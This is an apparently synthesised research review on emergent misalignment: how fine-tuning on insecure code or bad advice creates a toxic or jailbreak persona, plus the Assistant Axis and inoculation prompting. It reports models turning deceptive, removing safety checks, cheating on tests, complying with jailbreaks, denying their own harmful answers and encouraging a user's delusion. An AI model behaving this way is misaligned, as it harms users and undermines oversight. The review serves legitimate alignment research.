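Wang and colleagues also trained copies of GPT-4o on 6,000-example mixtures of good and bad data. With 5% bad data, or 300 examples, the misalignment score on the questions about world domination and quick money was still zero, but the toxic persona latent was already substantially more active, an early warning sign. Harmful answers appeared only when subtly wrong advice made up 25% of the health data, or insecure code 75% of the code data.

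The latent can also indicate problems that this evaluation misses. A copy of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests scored 0% for misalignment, but its toxic persona latent was more active than a control model's. In further tests, the model was more deceptive and more likely to remove safety checks.

The activation that rose early was inside the model, where a user can't see it, so this result doesn't support treating an odd tone as a warning. The satire latents, whose effects a user could notice, were less effective at detecting bad data, and not all the latents rose as the share of bad data increased. Developers with access to the activations have good reason to monitor the toxic persona, but the result is much less useful to someone who can only read the output.

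### Sarcasm features in four open models

GPT-4o's weights are not public, but Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search on models that anyone can download in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned two of Google's Gemma models, a Llama and a Qwen on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They compared each one with a copy trained on good advice in the same field, to cancel out changes caused by the subject matter alone. In all four models, the harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm, jailbreak characters, manipulation and role play. It weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity.

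Vetter and colleagues then steered the well-behaved copies, which gave misaligned answers at most 0.42% of the time without steering. A feature for a harmful jailbreak persona had the largest effect, raising the rate to 62% in Gemma 3. The sarcasm features had smaller effects. For the last column of the table, they suppressed the sarcasm feature in models that had been through the bad legal training.

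| Model | Sarcasm feature | Misaligned when steered with it | Misaligned with the strongest feature | Effect of suppressing sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Sarcastic asides | 11.3% | 62.1% (jailbreak persona) | 25.4% → 21.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Sarcastic praise | 10.4% | 35.9% (megalomaniac declarations) | 16.7% → 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Exaggerated sarcastic praise | 10.4% | 16.3% (Machiavellian strategist) | 21.3% → 5.0% |
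| Llama 3.1 8B | Irreverent parody | 9.2% | 24.6% (propagandistic praise) | 23.8% → 3.3% |

The most interesting result for the persona view comes from Qwen. Suppressing the feature for exaggerated sarcastic praise reduced the misalignment rate far more than suppressing the feature for a Machiavellian strategist, which only lowered it to 17.9%. So in this model, a feature for tone affected misalignment more than a feature for believing that the end justifies the means. The Llama suppression result is less trustworthy because all the figures for its parody feature are identical to those for an unrelated feature in Gemma 2, which looks like a copying error.

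Vetter and colleagues steered with 126 candidate features picked by hand, favouring sinister or mocking ones, and only 25 caused misalignment. In three of the models they also steered with 50 features drawn at random from those that training had shifted most, and the average misalignment rate was at most 0.2%. A feature that becomes stronger during harmful training therefore usually does not cause the harm.

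Two features in Gemma 2 are closer to ordinary verbal habits. One, for emphatic phrasing with many intensifiers and quantifiers, raised the misalignment rate to 15%, although only the medical training strengthened it noticeably. The harmful training weakened the other, for polite expressions of uncertainty, and restoring it in the model trained on bad medical advice reduced misalignment from 27.5% to 1.25%. Wu and colleagues' survey counts hedges as tics, but this kind of hedging seems to belong to a careful character. The judge saw only the finished answers, though, so it is hard to tell whether Gemma's choices improved or it became too tentative to say anything harmful. The features' names are also a language model's guesses.

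To find out where such features might come from, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through the models. The features for villainous personas responded to stories about villains and domination. The sarcasm features responded to documents on very different topics that shared irony, mockery or cynical criticism. This partly answers the objection about content, since the sarcasm features seem to respond to tone across many subjects. But the top documents for all the features were mostly blogs and opinion pieces on political or moral topics, along with fan pages about fictional characters. Mockery on the web often comes with hostility toward someone, and a model could have learned that association. The connection is only suggestive, because the documents stood in for the models' training data, which isn't public.

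Fine-tuning on documents of this kind did not produce coherent misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a Gemma 3 model that was incoherent about a third of the time. Training Gemma 3 on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents produced a rate of 10.4%, and the model stayed mostly coherent. Questions and answers based on random documents produced only 4.0% under the same settings, so the content mattered as well as the format. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may connect an existing character to the assistant role rather than teach a new one. If so, to give an assistant a villain's values, the training has to show the assistant itself speaking like a villain, not just include villains' speeches.

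### The assistant's own tone

OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up to the GPT-4o study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 latents whose activation decreased most during harmful training. Many had to do with answering questions or giving advice. The latent that decreased most, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona", is most active on texts that explain things to consumers in a tone similar to ChatGPT's default. In conversations, it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Other researchers have since described a comparable direction, which they call the Assistant Axis.

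Steering with this latent brought every misaligned model below 1% misalignment, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. A direction that makes GPT-4o sound like ChatGPT also changed its behavior to match, as the persona view predicts. The same view can explain why the misalignment is easy to undo. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model for 35 more steps on correct health advice. Only 0.5% of its answers were still misaligned, even though the new data had nothing to do with code.

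However, many of the latents that best restored good behaviour caused little misalignment when OpenAI subtracted them from the original model. OpenAI used GPT-5 to compare the answers, and it described those with less of the assistant persona as "creative, abstract, and whimsical" and those with more of it as clear, neutral and practical. A model could therefore move away from the assistant's usual tone without becoming harmful, because harm also seems to require something like the toxic persona. A habit of putting goblins into explanations of database indexes would fit "whimsical". None of these experiments links that habit to a weaker assistant persona, but if that were the cause, the habit would be a sign of a changed character and not of harmful values.

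### Whether training strengthens the persona depends on the method

All of this evidence comes from models that had become misaligned. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) asked when harmful training strengthens the persona. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. They used the persona-vector formula to compute a direction for the misaligned persona, then took the cosine between this direction and the change that training caused in the model's activations.

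| Training on insecure code | Cosine with the persona direction |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 |

LoRA moved the model toward the persona, more so at lower ranks, while full fine-tuning moved it slightly away. In the main comparison, 3.4% of answers were misaligned after LoRA at rank 32 and 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small LoRA has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training uses a character that already fits the data, whereas full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the skill separately. They also computed how the training loss changes along the persona direction. Moving toward the persona reduced the loss on insecure code at the start of training but made almost no difference after full fine-tuning.

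Full fine-tuning is not always safe. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time. Wang and colleagues also fully fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which did cause broad misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt think insecure code may be closer to the misaligned character in GPT-4o than in Qwen, but they can't inspect GPT-4o's activations, so this remains a hypothesis. Scale also matters, since LoRA training on insecure code had little effect on the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen.

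Their results also show how easily a single measurement can make two personas look alike. The researchers extracted persona directions from models trained on four kinds of harmful data. The directions from financial advice and extreme-sports advice had a cosine of 0.57, which fell to 0.04 after the researchers rescaled the activation space to correct for its uneven spread. The largest remaining overlap was 0.27, between insecure code and medical advice, while directions from repeated training runs on insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with one another. Emergent misalignment in Qwen therefore involves several largely separate directions that share a small component.

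These directions affect behaviour. Removing a model's own persona direction roughly halved its misalignment after bad medical training, from 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction had no such effect. However, when Drake and Eberstadt pushed a 7B model away from the persona during training on the medical data, 50% of the finished model's answers were misaligned instead of 24%. The training had apparently compensated for the push. A developer who pushes against a persona during training to separate a manner from the values that come with it could therefore strengthen the persona.

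Drake and Eberstadt measured misalignment, so their work applies to verbal habits only by analogy. If training on a verbal habit has effects like those of training on insecure code, the same thousand goblin metaphors might change Qwen's character when a developer trains it with a small LoRA, but only teach it to use the metaphor when the developer updates all of its weights.

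## The view that the link depends on what a habit implies about the speaker

An intermediate view is that models learn characters from text, but not every verbal habit belongs to a particular kind of character. On this view, training on a habit changes a model's values only to the extent that the habit, in the model's training text, is evidence of what kind of person is speaking. Swearing is probably some evidence, because people who swear differ on average from people who don't. Mentioning goblins in an answer about database indexes may be no evidence, if kind and cruel writers do it equally rarely.

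In the example of the assistant and the cynic, harmful answers about cars made sarcasm more likely. The same rule works in the other direction, from a manner of speaking to the speaker's values:

$$P(\text{persona} \mid \text{style}) \propto P(\text{style} \mid \text{persona}) \times P(\text{persona})$$

The symbol ∝ means that the products on the right still have to be divided by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

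### A worked example with swearing

Suppose a model has learned three personas and then trains on an answer that contains swearing. All the numbers here are invented.

| Persona | Prior | Chance of swearing | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite assistant | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.00098 | 10% |
| Crude but well-meaning | 0.015 | 0.5 | 0.0075 | 75% |
| Malicious | 0.005 | 0.3 | 0.0015 | 15% |

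The swearing has changed the model's values, though much less than its manner. The most likely speaker is now someone crude who means well, but the probability of the malicious persona has also risen from 0.5% to 15%. If that persona gives harmful advice half the time and the other two give it 1% of the time, the expected share of harmful answers rises from 1.2% to 8.4%.

More swearing eventually makes the malicious persona less likely. Each further answer favours the crude persona over the malicious one by a ratio of 0.5 to 0.3, and after nine answers the malicious persona's probability is 0.3%, lower than at the start. This calculation generously treats the answers as independent evidence, but it shows that a small amount of a habit can suggest a different character than a large amount does.

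Now suppose all three personas mention goblins in 2% of their answers. Multiplying each prior by 0.02 gives products that add up to 0.02, and dividing by that sum gives back the original priors. The result would be the same if the chance were one in a million. Only the ratios between the personas' chances matter, so a habit can be strange and noticeable without being evidence of which persona is speaking.

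The ratios also depend on the context. If the user has asked for swearing, the polite assistant might swear with probability 0.8 and the other two with probability 0.9. The posteriors are then about 97.8%, 1.7% and 0.6%, almost the same as the priors.

A real model would have to learn the chances from its training text, and they may not match a developer's intuition. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then sometimes answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, claiming, for example, that the United States has 38 states. The bird names were evidence about the speaker's era, and the model's other answers changed to match. By the same logic, "delve" might now be evidence that the speaker is an ordinary chatbot, since the web contains so much chatbot text. Training a model to use the word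 would then strengthen the usual assistant persona, if it had any effect.

### Emergent misalignment as inference about a role

Marks and colleagues apply Wang and colleagues' explanation of emergent misalignment to training in general. In their persona selection model, each training example makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that question. Someone who hides a security hole in a stranger's code is probably malicious, subversive or sarcastic, while someone who writes the same code for a security class is just being helpful. This difference would explain why Betley and colleagues found no misalignment on their main questions after training on the classroom version.

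One argument that the bad behaviour comes from inference rather than simple damage to the weights is that the model consistently gives harmful advice on many subjects instead of failing at random. Brief fine-tuning on correct health advice can also undo the behaviour. Fine-tuning can improve a model in a similar way. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which training a model on one set of facts made it more truthful about unrelated ones, as if it had moved toward a truthful persona.

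If the model draws a conclusion about the speaker, giving it a different explanation for the same answers should block that conclusion. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this with GPT-4.1. They put the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example, then tested the model without it. The prompt greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, cheating on tasks and answers that expressed unpopular aesthetic tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviours, such as writing insecure code. A more specific prompt, describing the model's code as often having a subtle error, also worked, but a similarly worded placebo that described the model only as writing code for users did not.

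Tan and colleagues suggest that the model would otherwise infer malice from the data, but the prompt provides another explanation. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying teaches the child to bully.

However, the technique also works on habits that don't suggest malice or reflect on the speaker's character. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on correct answers to maths problems, all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the prompt "You always speak in Spanish" was used during training, the model learned to use capitals but kept answering in English. Their more general explanation is that the prompt makes the data less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's behaviour in all contexts.

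*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues with the same main title, sketches a mathematical account that doesn't mention personas. In this account, training moves a trait to the level the reward favours, and a fraction of the change carries over to other contexts. Suppose the reward favours swearing in every answer and half of the change carries over. A model that almost never swears must change by nearly 100 percentage points, so its swearing in ordinary conversations rises by about 50 points. If a prompt already makes it swear in 90% of answers during training, it changes by only 10 points, and 5 carry over. The intermediate view also predicts that inoculation works, but its success is weak evidence for that view because this simpler account predicts it too.

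### How strong is the inference?

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compares two explanations of broad misalignment, one that the model makes inferences about the author of its training data, and the other that misalignment is a by-product of weight changes that serve the narrow task. The experiments use only Qwen2.5-14B. Before any training, Nadaf computed the first weight update that insecure code would cause, and how much this update would favour misaligned answers over aligned ones on unrelated questions. For comparison, Nadaf did the same with identical code paired with an educational request.

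At the first step of training, the version without the educational excuse pushed this model harder toward misalignment in 69% of 75 groups of prompts. Since the code was identical, the difference must come from the requests and the intent the model inferred from them. But the difference was only about 7% of the total push, and ordinary friendly chat data pushed slightly more in the misaligned direction than insecure code did. After full training, the difference had disappeared from the model's behaviour or even reversed. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version.

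Nadaf's other main experiment supports inference more strongly. The original model processed the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions representing the speaker. About 82% of this set lay outside a similar set for writing style, so the model seems to represent the speaker partly separately from the style, as the intermediate view requires. Removing the speaker directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect. But the model also stopped showing the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, so the intervention may have removed its ability to play any bad character.

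### Training on a character and training on mistakes

Wrong advice is ambiguous evidence about the speaker, because a careless or ignorant person might give it as easily as a malicious one. Openly malicious advice should therefore change a model more. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B. They had GPT-5 answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating assistant, with 6,000 answers per character in each field. They trained some copies of the models on these answers and others on incorrect advice without an explicit character.

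The evil data caused substantial misalignment in both models, while incorrect advice caused almost none. General knowledge stayed nearly constant after the evil training and got worse after the incorrect advice, so a loss of ability can't explain the misalignment. Su and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can change a latent disposition, which they call character, and that this disposition carries over to subjects outside the training data.

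The comparison is limited because GPT-5's instructions for the evil character required "overt malice", so the models trained directly on malicious text and didn't have to infer malice from a manner of speaking. The scoring also excluded answers that were merely wrong, which partly explains why training on incorrect advice looks so harmless here, although it caused broad misalignment in GPT-4o.

The sycophantic character is closer to a stylistic quirk. GPT-5's instructions for it specified flattery and servile agreement, and included nothing about harming people. Su and colleagues gave the models requests for harmful instructions, framed to suit the character. The original models complied with none of them, but the flattering Llama complied with 56% and the flattering Qwen with 45%. This fits the view well, because a flatterer who can't refuse requests is a familiar type of person. But it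 doesn't isolate the effect of flattery, because the training data also taught the models to agree with users who were wrong. Su and colleagues also acknowledge that their measurements of persona vectors are correlational.

### The misaligned persona is not always consistent

The worked example treats persona as one variable with three values. If that were right, a model that had moved toward the malicious persona would both behave maliciously and describe itself as malicious. To check this, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. Each model answered 350 questions ten times, and a judge scored the answers for harm. In 150 trials, each model also read descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and chose the one it resembled more.

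| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, sports and medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

All six models were harmful, but three identified with the aligned system every time. These three also usually failed to recognise their harmful answers as their own. When asked to pick its own answer from a pair, the insecure-code model was right 97% of the time if that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time if it was harmful. The financial-advice model, by contrast, recognised 99% of its harmful answers. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same division, less sharply. In a preliminary analysis, the internal directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly perpendicular in every model.

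It is simpler to suppose that a persona consists of several variables, and that each kind of training data changes some of them, than to suppose a single malicious persona. A single malicious persona could explain why a programmer who hides security holes would also deny hiding them. But a doctor who gives dangerous advice has just as much reason to lie, and the medical model's answers described it as misaligned. If a persona has several variables, a verbal habit could be strong evidence about one part of a character, such as its politeness, but not about its honesty.

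A model can apparently learn to play a character without adopting the character's beliefs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that training a model to speak as a character made it perform the character fluently but hardly changed what it internally represented as true. Emergent misalignment, by contrast, changed that representation broadly.

### Where the analogy with Bayes' rule fails

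Updating by Bayes' rule changes the probability of each persona but not each persona's chance of swearing. Gradient training can change either. To make swearing more likely, it can raise the probability of the crude persona, or it can raise the polite assistant's own chance of swearing from 0.001 to nearly 1. The second change fits the training answers just as well without changing the model's values. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which change training will make.

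Marks and colleagues expect training to favour existing personas because reusing them is easier than building new behaviour, but they think it is somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning strictly as conditioning on evidence. Drake and Eberstadt's results support this view. If fine-tuning were strictly conditioning, its outcome would depend only on the priors and the data, yet training Qwen on the same insecure code moved it toward the misaligned persona under LoRA and slightly away from it under full fine-tuning.

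Fine-tuning may also damage the personas themselves. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training makes a model worse at keeping different characters distinct, as well as making dark ones more likely. It bases this on questionnaires that models answered while playing different people. Bayes' rule doesn't account for such damage, because it only reweights a fixed list of hypotheses.

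### Predictions that separate the three views

The views lead to different predictions about how a model's advice after each of the following kinds of training would compare with the advice of a control model trained on the same subjects in a neutral manner.

| Training | Surface artifact | One persona | Evidence about the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing nobody asked for | No change | Change | Some change, probably toward a crude but kind character |
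| Swearing at the user's request | No change | Change | Little or no change |
| A habit equally common among kind and cruel speakers | No change | Change | No change |

The intermediate view could be made to fit any result, because a researcher can always decide afterward whether a habit was evidence of malice. Researchers could prevent this by making predictions before the experiment. They could give a base model passages by kind and cruel speakers, measure how likely each habit is in the next sentence, and use the ratio of the two probabilities to predict which habits will change the model's advice and by how much.

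A more demanding experiment would train a model to associate a habit with a kind of speaker, then test whether the habit alone changes its behavior. Tan and colleagues have shown that a two-stage design can work. They taught Qwen2.5-7B that "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" in Spanish, and found that an inoculation prompt relying on such an association worked only after the model had learned it. A researcher could train one copy of a model on stories in which cruel characters talk about goblins and another on stories in which kind characters do, then train both on the same harmless answers that often mention goblins. This second stage should make the first copy start giving worse advice than the second if the habit is evidence about the speaker, but should not change either copy's advice if the habit is a surface artifact.

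## Whether the internal directions for manner and values overlap

The predictions so far concern models that are trained further, but the three views also disagree about what a model contains before that training. If style and values belong to one persona, a direction for mockery and a direction for cruelty should overlap, or at least share a component. If habits are surface artifacts, the two directions should be nearly perpendicular. On the intermediate view, the overlap should vary by habit, and might be large for sneering and close to zero for mentioning goblins. Researchers have computed hundreds of trait directions in open models, which allows a partial test.

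### A map of 275 characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to help write 275 roles, such as *consultant*, *gamer*, *oracle* and *hive*, and five system prompts for each role. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. One question is about how the model views people who take credit for others' work, since an acerbic character and a diplomatic one should answer it differently. A judge model rated how fully each answer adopted the role. Lu and colleagues discarded the answers that didn't adopt it, then averaged the middle-layer activations over the rest to get a vector for the role. Some roles have two vectors, one for answers that adopt the role completely and one for answers that still mention being an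 AI, so each model has between 377 and 463 vectors.

To find the main ways in which these vectors differ, they used principal component analysis (PCA). The first component is the direction along which the vectors vary most:

$$w_1 = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \sum_i \big(w \cdot (r_i - \bar r)\big)^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the vector for role $i$ and $\bar r$ is the average of the role vectors. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Four components account for 70% of the variation in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

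In all three models, the first component runs from fantastical characters such as *bard*, *ghost* and *leviathan* to *evaluator*, *reviewer* and *consultant*. The roles' positions on it correlate above 0.92 between every pair of models. When a model answers as the default assistant, its activation is 3% of the full range from the consultant end, but somewhere in the middle on the other leading components. The largest difference between these models' representations of characters is therefore roughly how much each character resembles the default assistant.

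Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis directly, as the default assistant's average activation minus the average activation over the fully adopted roles. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component is above 0.71.

### Traits of manner and character line up

They repeated the procedure with 240 traits instead of roles, this time using the persona-vector formula. For each model, the table lists the five traits whose vectors are most similar to the default assistant's activation and the five least similar.

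| Model | Most like the assistant | Least like the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | calm, methodical, structuralist, moderate, conscientious | poetic, petty, zealous, romantic, disorganized |
| Qwen 3 32B | pensive, educational, meticulous, earnest, generous | flippant, impulsive, nonchalant, irreverent, goofy |
| Llama 3.3 70B | strategic, patient, diplomatic, generous, supportive | edgy, petty, irreverent, sarcastic, flippant |

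In Llama, sarcasm and flippancy are at the same end as pettiness, and generosity is at the opposite end. On Qwen's Assistant Axis, *dramatic* and *enigmatic* are with *subversive* on the side away from the Assistant. These groupings are roughly what the one-persona view predicts.

However, two traits can line up on an axis without overlapping much with each other. Suppose a manner $s$ and a value $v$ are unit vectors that each have a cosine of 0.5 with the axis $a$. Then $s = 0.5a + s'$ and $v = 0.5a + v'$, where $s'$ and $v'$ are perpendicular to $a$, and

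$$s \cdot v = 0.25 + s' \cdot v'$$

The last term can range from −0.75 to 0.75, so the cosine between the manner and the value can range from −0.5 to 1. If the remainders are orthogonal, the cosine is 0.25.

The second component of the trait vectors favours the surface view. In Qwen and Llama it runs from *literal*, *reserved* and *grounded* to *rhetorical*, *metaphorical* and *artistic*. These traits are closer to a verbal habit than flippancy is, and ChatGPT's goblins appeared mostly in metaphors. *Conscientious* is one of the traits that mark the first component, and principal components are always perpendicular. That doesn't make metaphor perpendicular to conscientiousness, though, because a trait can have a high cosine with the second component and a moderate one with the first. *Poetic* is among the top five traits on the second component in Llama, but among the five least like the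 assistant in Gemma.

The third component is harder to explain on the surface view. In Qwen, one end has *benevolent*, *forgiving* and *empathetic*, and the other has *esoteric*, *erudite*, *specialized*, *cynical* and *callous*. Llama's version has *casual*, *accessible* and *forgiving* at one end and *technical*, *bombastic* and *erudite* at the other. Learned vocabulary isn't cruel, so the mixture needs explaining. One explanation that fits the intermediate view is that, in the models' training text, people who write obscurely come across as colder than people who write plainly.

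That reading depends on a list of five adjectives, and with so few words, a reader could easily see a pattern that isn't there. Lu and colleagues named the components by looking at the traits with the highest and lowest cosines, and they note that understanding the components more rigorously would require steering experiments.

### Steering away from the assistant

The evidence for the Assistant Axis is stronger, because Lu and colleagues also steered with it. They chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as *lawyer* and *debugger*, which a model normally plays while identifying itself as an AI. They then asked questions such as "Who are you?" while adding a multiple of the axis pointing away from the assistant.

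Moderate steering made the models stop identifying as AI models. Qwen, asked to be a debugger, introduced itself as a software developer called Alex Carter with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering also changed the prose. Gemma, in the role of a statistician, called itself "a devotee of the statistical gospel" and wrote about the bitter tang of a Type II error. Gemma and Llama both became mystical and theatrical under the strongest steering. Qwen more often invented a human biography, though it also became mystical with enough steering. A single direction can therefore change both a model's manner and who it claims to be.

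Steering along the assistant direction also affects harmful behaviour. Lu and colleagues tested 1,100 jailbreaks, each pairing a harmful question with a prompt that assigns the model a character likely to answer it. Without steering, the jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. Steering toward the assistant reduced the rate significantly, usually because the model gave a harmless answer, not because it refused. Steering away raised the rate only slightly. Strong steering also made the output worse in general, so some of the strangeness at the extreme may come from the strength of the steering.

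Distance from the assistant is a poor measure of values, though. In another experiment, Qwen answered an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful request. The first answer's position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers to the request at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation. *Angel* and *demon* are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A model that starts to write like a prophet has probably moved away from its usual character, but a user can't tell from the style alone which character has replaced it.

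Ordinary requests can cause some of this movement. Messages asking for a particular authorial voice, including one for prose that was "rougher, more ironic", were among those that left a model furthest from the assistant. But on average, conversations about writing and code stayed within the assistant's normal range. The large shifts came in conversations about emotional problems and the model's own nature.

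One of these shows manner and conduct changing together. A simulated user told Qwen that it was more than a pattern matcher, and Qwen at first hedged. As its activations moved away from the assistant, the hedges disappeared and it told the user, whose family was worried, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Lu and colleagues replayed the conversation while preventing the activations from falling below a typical value on the axis:

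$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\, 0)$$

where $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the minimum. If the activation is already above $\tau$, nothing changes. With this limit, Qwen hedged again and stopped encouraging the delusion. Applied to the jailbreaks, the limit reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. Counting metaphors and hedges in the two sets of answers would be a cheap way to find out how much of the manner goes with the harm.

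The association between helpfulness and a certain kind of speaker seems to predate assistant training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the finished Gemma and Llama 3.1 70B models and used it to steer the corresponding base models. When steered toward the assistant, the base models' completions of "My job is to" described supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, more often and religious callings less often. This fits both views that involve a persona and doesn't help decide between them, because under either one a consultant's tone is evidence about a consultant's values.

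### Reading a cosine of 0.09

The Assistant Axis shows that traits have something in common, but measurements between pairs of traits seem to show very little overlap. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) computed directions for the Big Five personality traits and found that the average cosine between them was about 0.09 in Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.08 in Gemma 3 27B.

Is 0.09 small? An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers. Take any direction as the first axis of the space and pick a second direction at random. The cosine between them is the first coordinate of the second direction's unit vector. The squares of its 4,096 coordinates add up to 1, and none of the coordinates is special, so the square of the first one is on average 1/4,096. The typical cosine is therefore

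$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{4096}} = \frac{1}{64} \approx 0.016$$

A cosine of 0.09 is nearly six times that. But it also means that less than 1% of one vector's squared length lies along the other, since $0.09^2 = 0.0081$. Which of these facts matters depends on what the vector is used for.

Steering with a style vector can also shift activations substantially along a value direction, even when the two directions overlap only slightly. In a hypothetical model whose activations have a length of 64 and spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, a typical activation is about 1 unit from zero along any given direction. If the style vector has a length of 32, half that of the activation, and its cosine with the value direction is 0.09, adding it moves the activation $32 \times 0.09 \approx 2.9$ units along the value direction, about three times the typical distance from zero. Whether that changes the model's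 choices depends on the later layers and on how unevenly real activations spread.

An average also doesn't show the individual pairs, which is a serious problem here because negative cosines can cancel positive ones. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* reports all ten pairwise cosines for its own Big Five vectors.

| | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
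| Conscientiousness | 0.33 | | | |
| Extraversion | 0.25 | 0.04 | | |
| Neuroticism | −0.55 | −0.41 | −0.46 | |
| Openness | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.68 | −0.48 |

The average of these ten numbers is 0.01, smaller than the 0.09 that Li and colleagues report. If we ignore the signs, the average is 0.39. The positive and negative overlaps cancel almost completely, so the signed average alone would suggest that the traits are independent. Li and colleagues also found that neuroticism points away from conscientiousness and extraversion, so their average includes some cancellation too. It could therefore come from traits that are mostly separate or from traits that overlap a good deal.

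Feng and colleagues describe their personality vectors as approximately orthogonal (nearly perpendicular), but they too found exceptions. They computed a separate vector for each end of the five dimensions, and the vectors for *nervous* and *careless* had a positive cosine similarity. Their explanation is that text about anxious people often describes lapses of attention. If so, the overlap comes from how people write, as expected under the intermediate view.

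Of the Big Five traits, extraversion is the closest to a manner and agreeableness the closest to a value. Extraversion includes being talkative and enthusiastic, while agreeableness includes compassion. The cosine between their vectors is 0.25, so steering for extraversion moves the activation a quarter as far along the agreeableness direction as along the extraversion one. But when Feng and colleagues added their *outgoing* vector and subtracted their *compassionate* one, the model still scored high for extraversion on a set of everyday scenarios while its agreeableness fell, so a developer could apparently make this model sociable without making it kind. Extraversion is much broader than a verbal habit, however, since it covers how a person spends their free time as well as how they talk.

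### Taking directions apart and adding them together

If traits overlap only by accident, a researcher should be able to remove the overlap and keep the traits. The loss of steering strength that *Activation-Space Personality Steering* found after making all five directions perpendicular is partly simple geometry. Extraversion and openness have a cosine of 0.68, so when a researcher subtracts the openness component from the extraversion vector, the length that remains is

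$$\sqrt{1 - 0.68^2} \approx 0.73$$

of the original. Restoring the length doesn't restore the direction, which now has a cosine of 0.73 with the old one. The paper's solution was to separate only pairs with a cosine above 0.5 and leave the weaker overlaps alone. It argues that some traits need shared structure for the text to be coherent, and that removing this structure pushes activations outside their natural range.

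The vectors may instead score worse without their shared component because the definitions of extraversion and openness overlap, whatever the structure inside the model. The judge that scored the steered answers was told to look for signs that included enthusiasm and positive feeling for extraversion and curiosity for openness, and people who are keen to try new things usually sound enthusiastic. The experiment shows that the shared component contributes to the scores, but not whether it contributes manner, disposition or both.

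One of the paper's examples suggests that the direction for conscientiousness affects both manner and values. The model was asked how it would approach an essay for a test that all its classmates had already passed. Steered toward high conscientiousness, it produced a numbered six-step plan. Steered toward low conscientiousness, it proposed copying something from the internet and playing video games, in short exclamations with broken grammar. Conscientiousness is a disposition to work carefully and honestly, but steering along its direction also changed the punctuation and layout. The direction came from dialogues that people with high or low conscientiousness might plausibly write, and such people may well write differently.

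Zeng and colleagues steered with two traits at once. They took 19 general traits from their larger inventory, including both habits of speech (hyperbolic, sarcastic, loquacious) and dispositions (evil, agreeableness, conscientiousness). For each of the 171 possible pairs, they added both vectors to Qwen3-8B at layer 20, each at a strength of 2.5, and compared the scores for the two traits with the scores from steering with each vector alone.

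Both traits survived in 64 pairs, meaning that each scored at least 50 out of 100 and lost no more than 20 points. In 67 pairs, one trait survived and the other lost more than 20 points. In the remaining 40, both lost more than 20 points, and all of these pairs combined two traits that the model rarely shows without steering.

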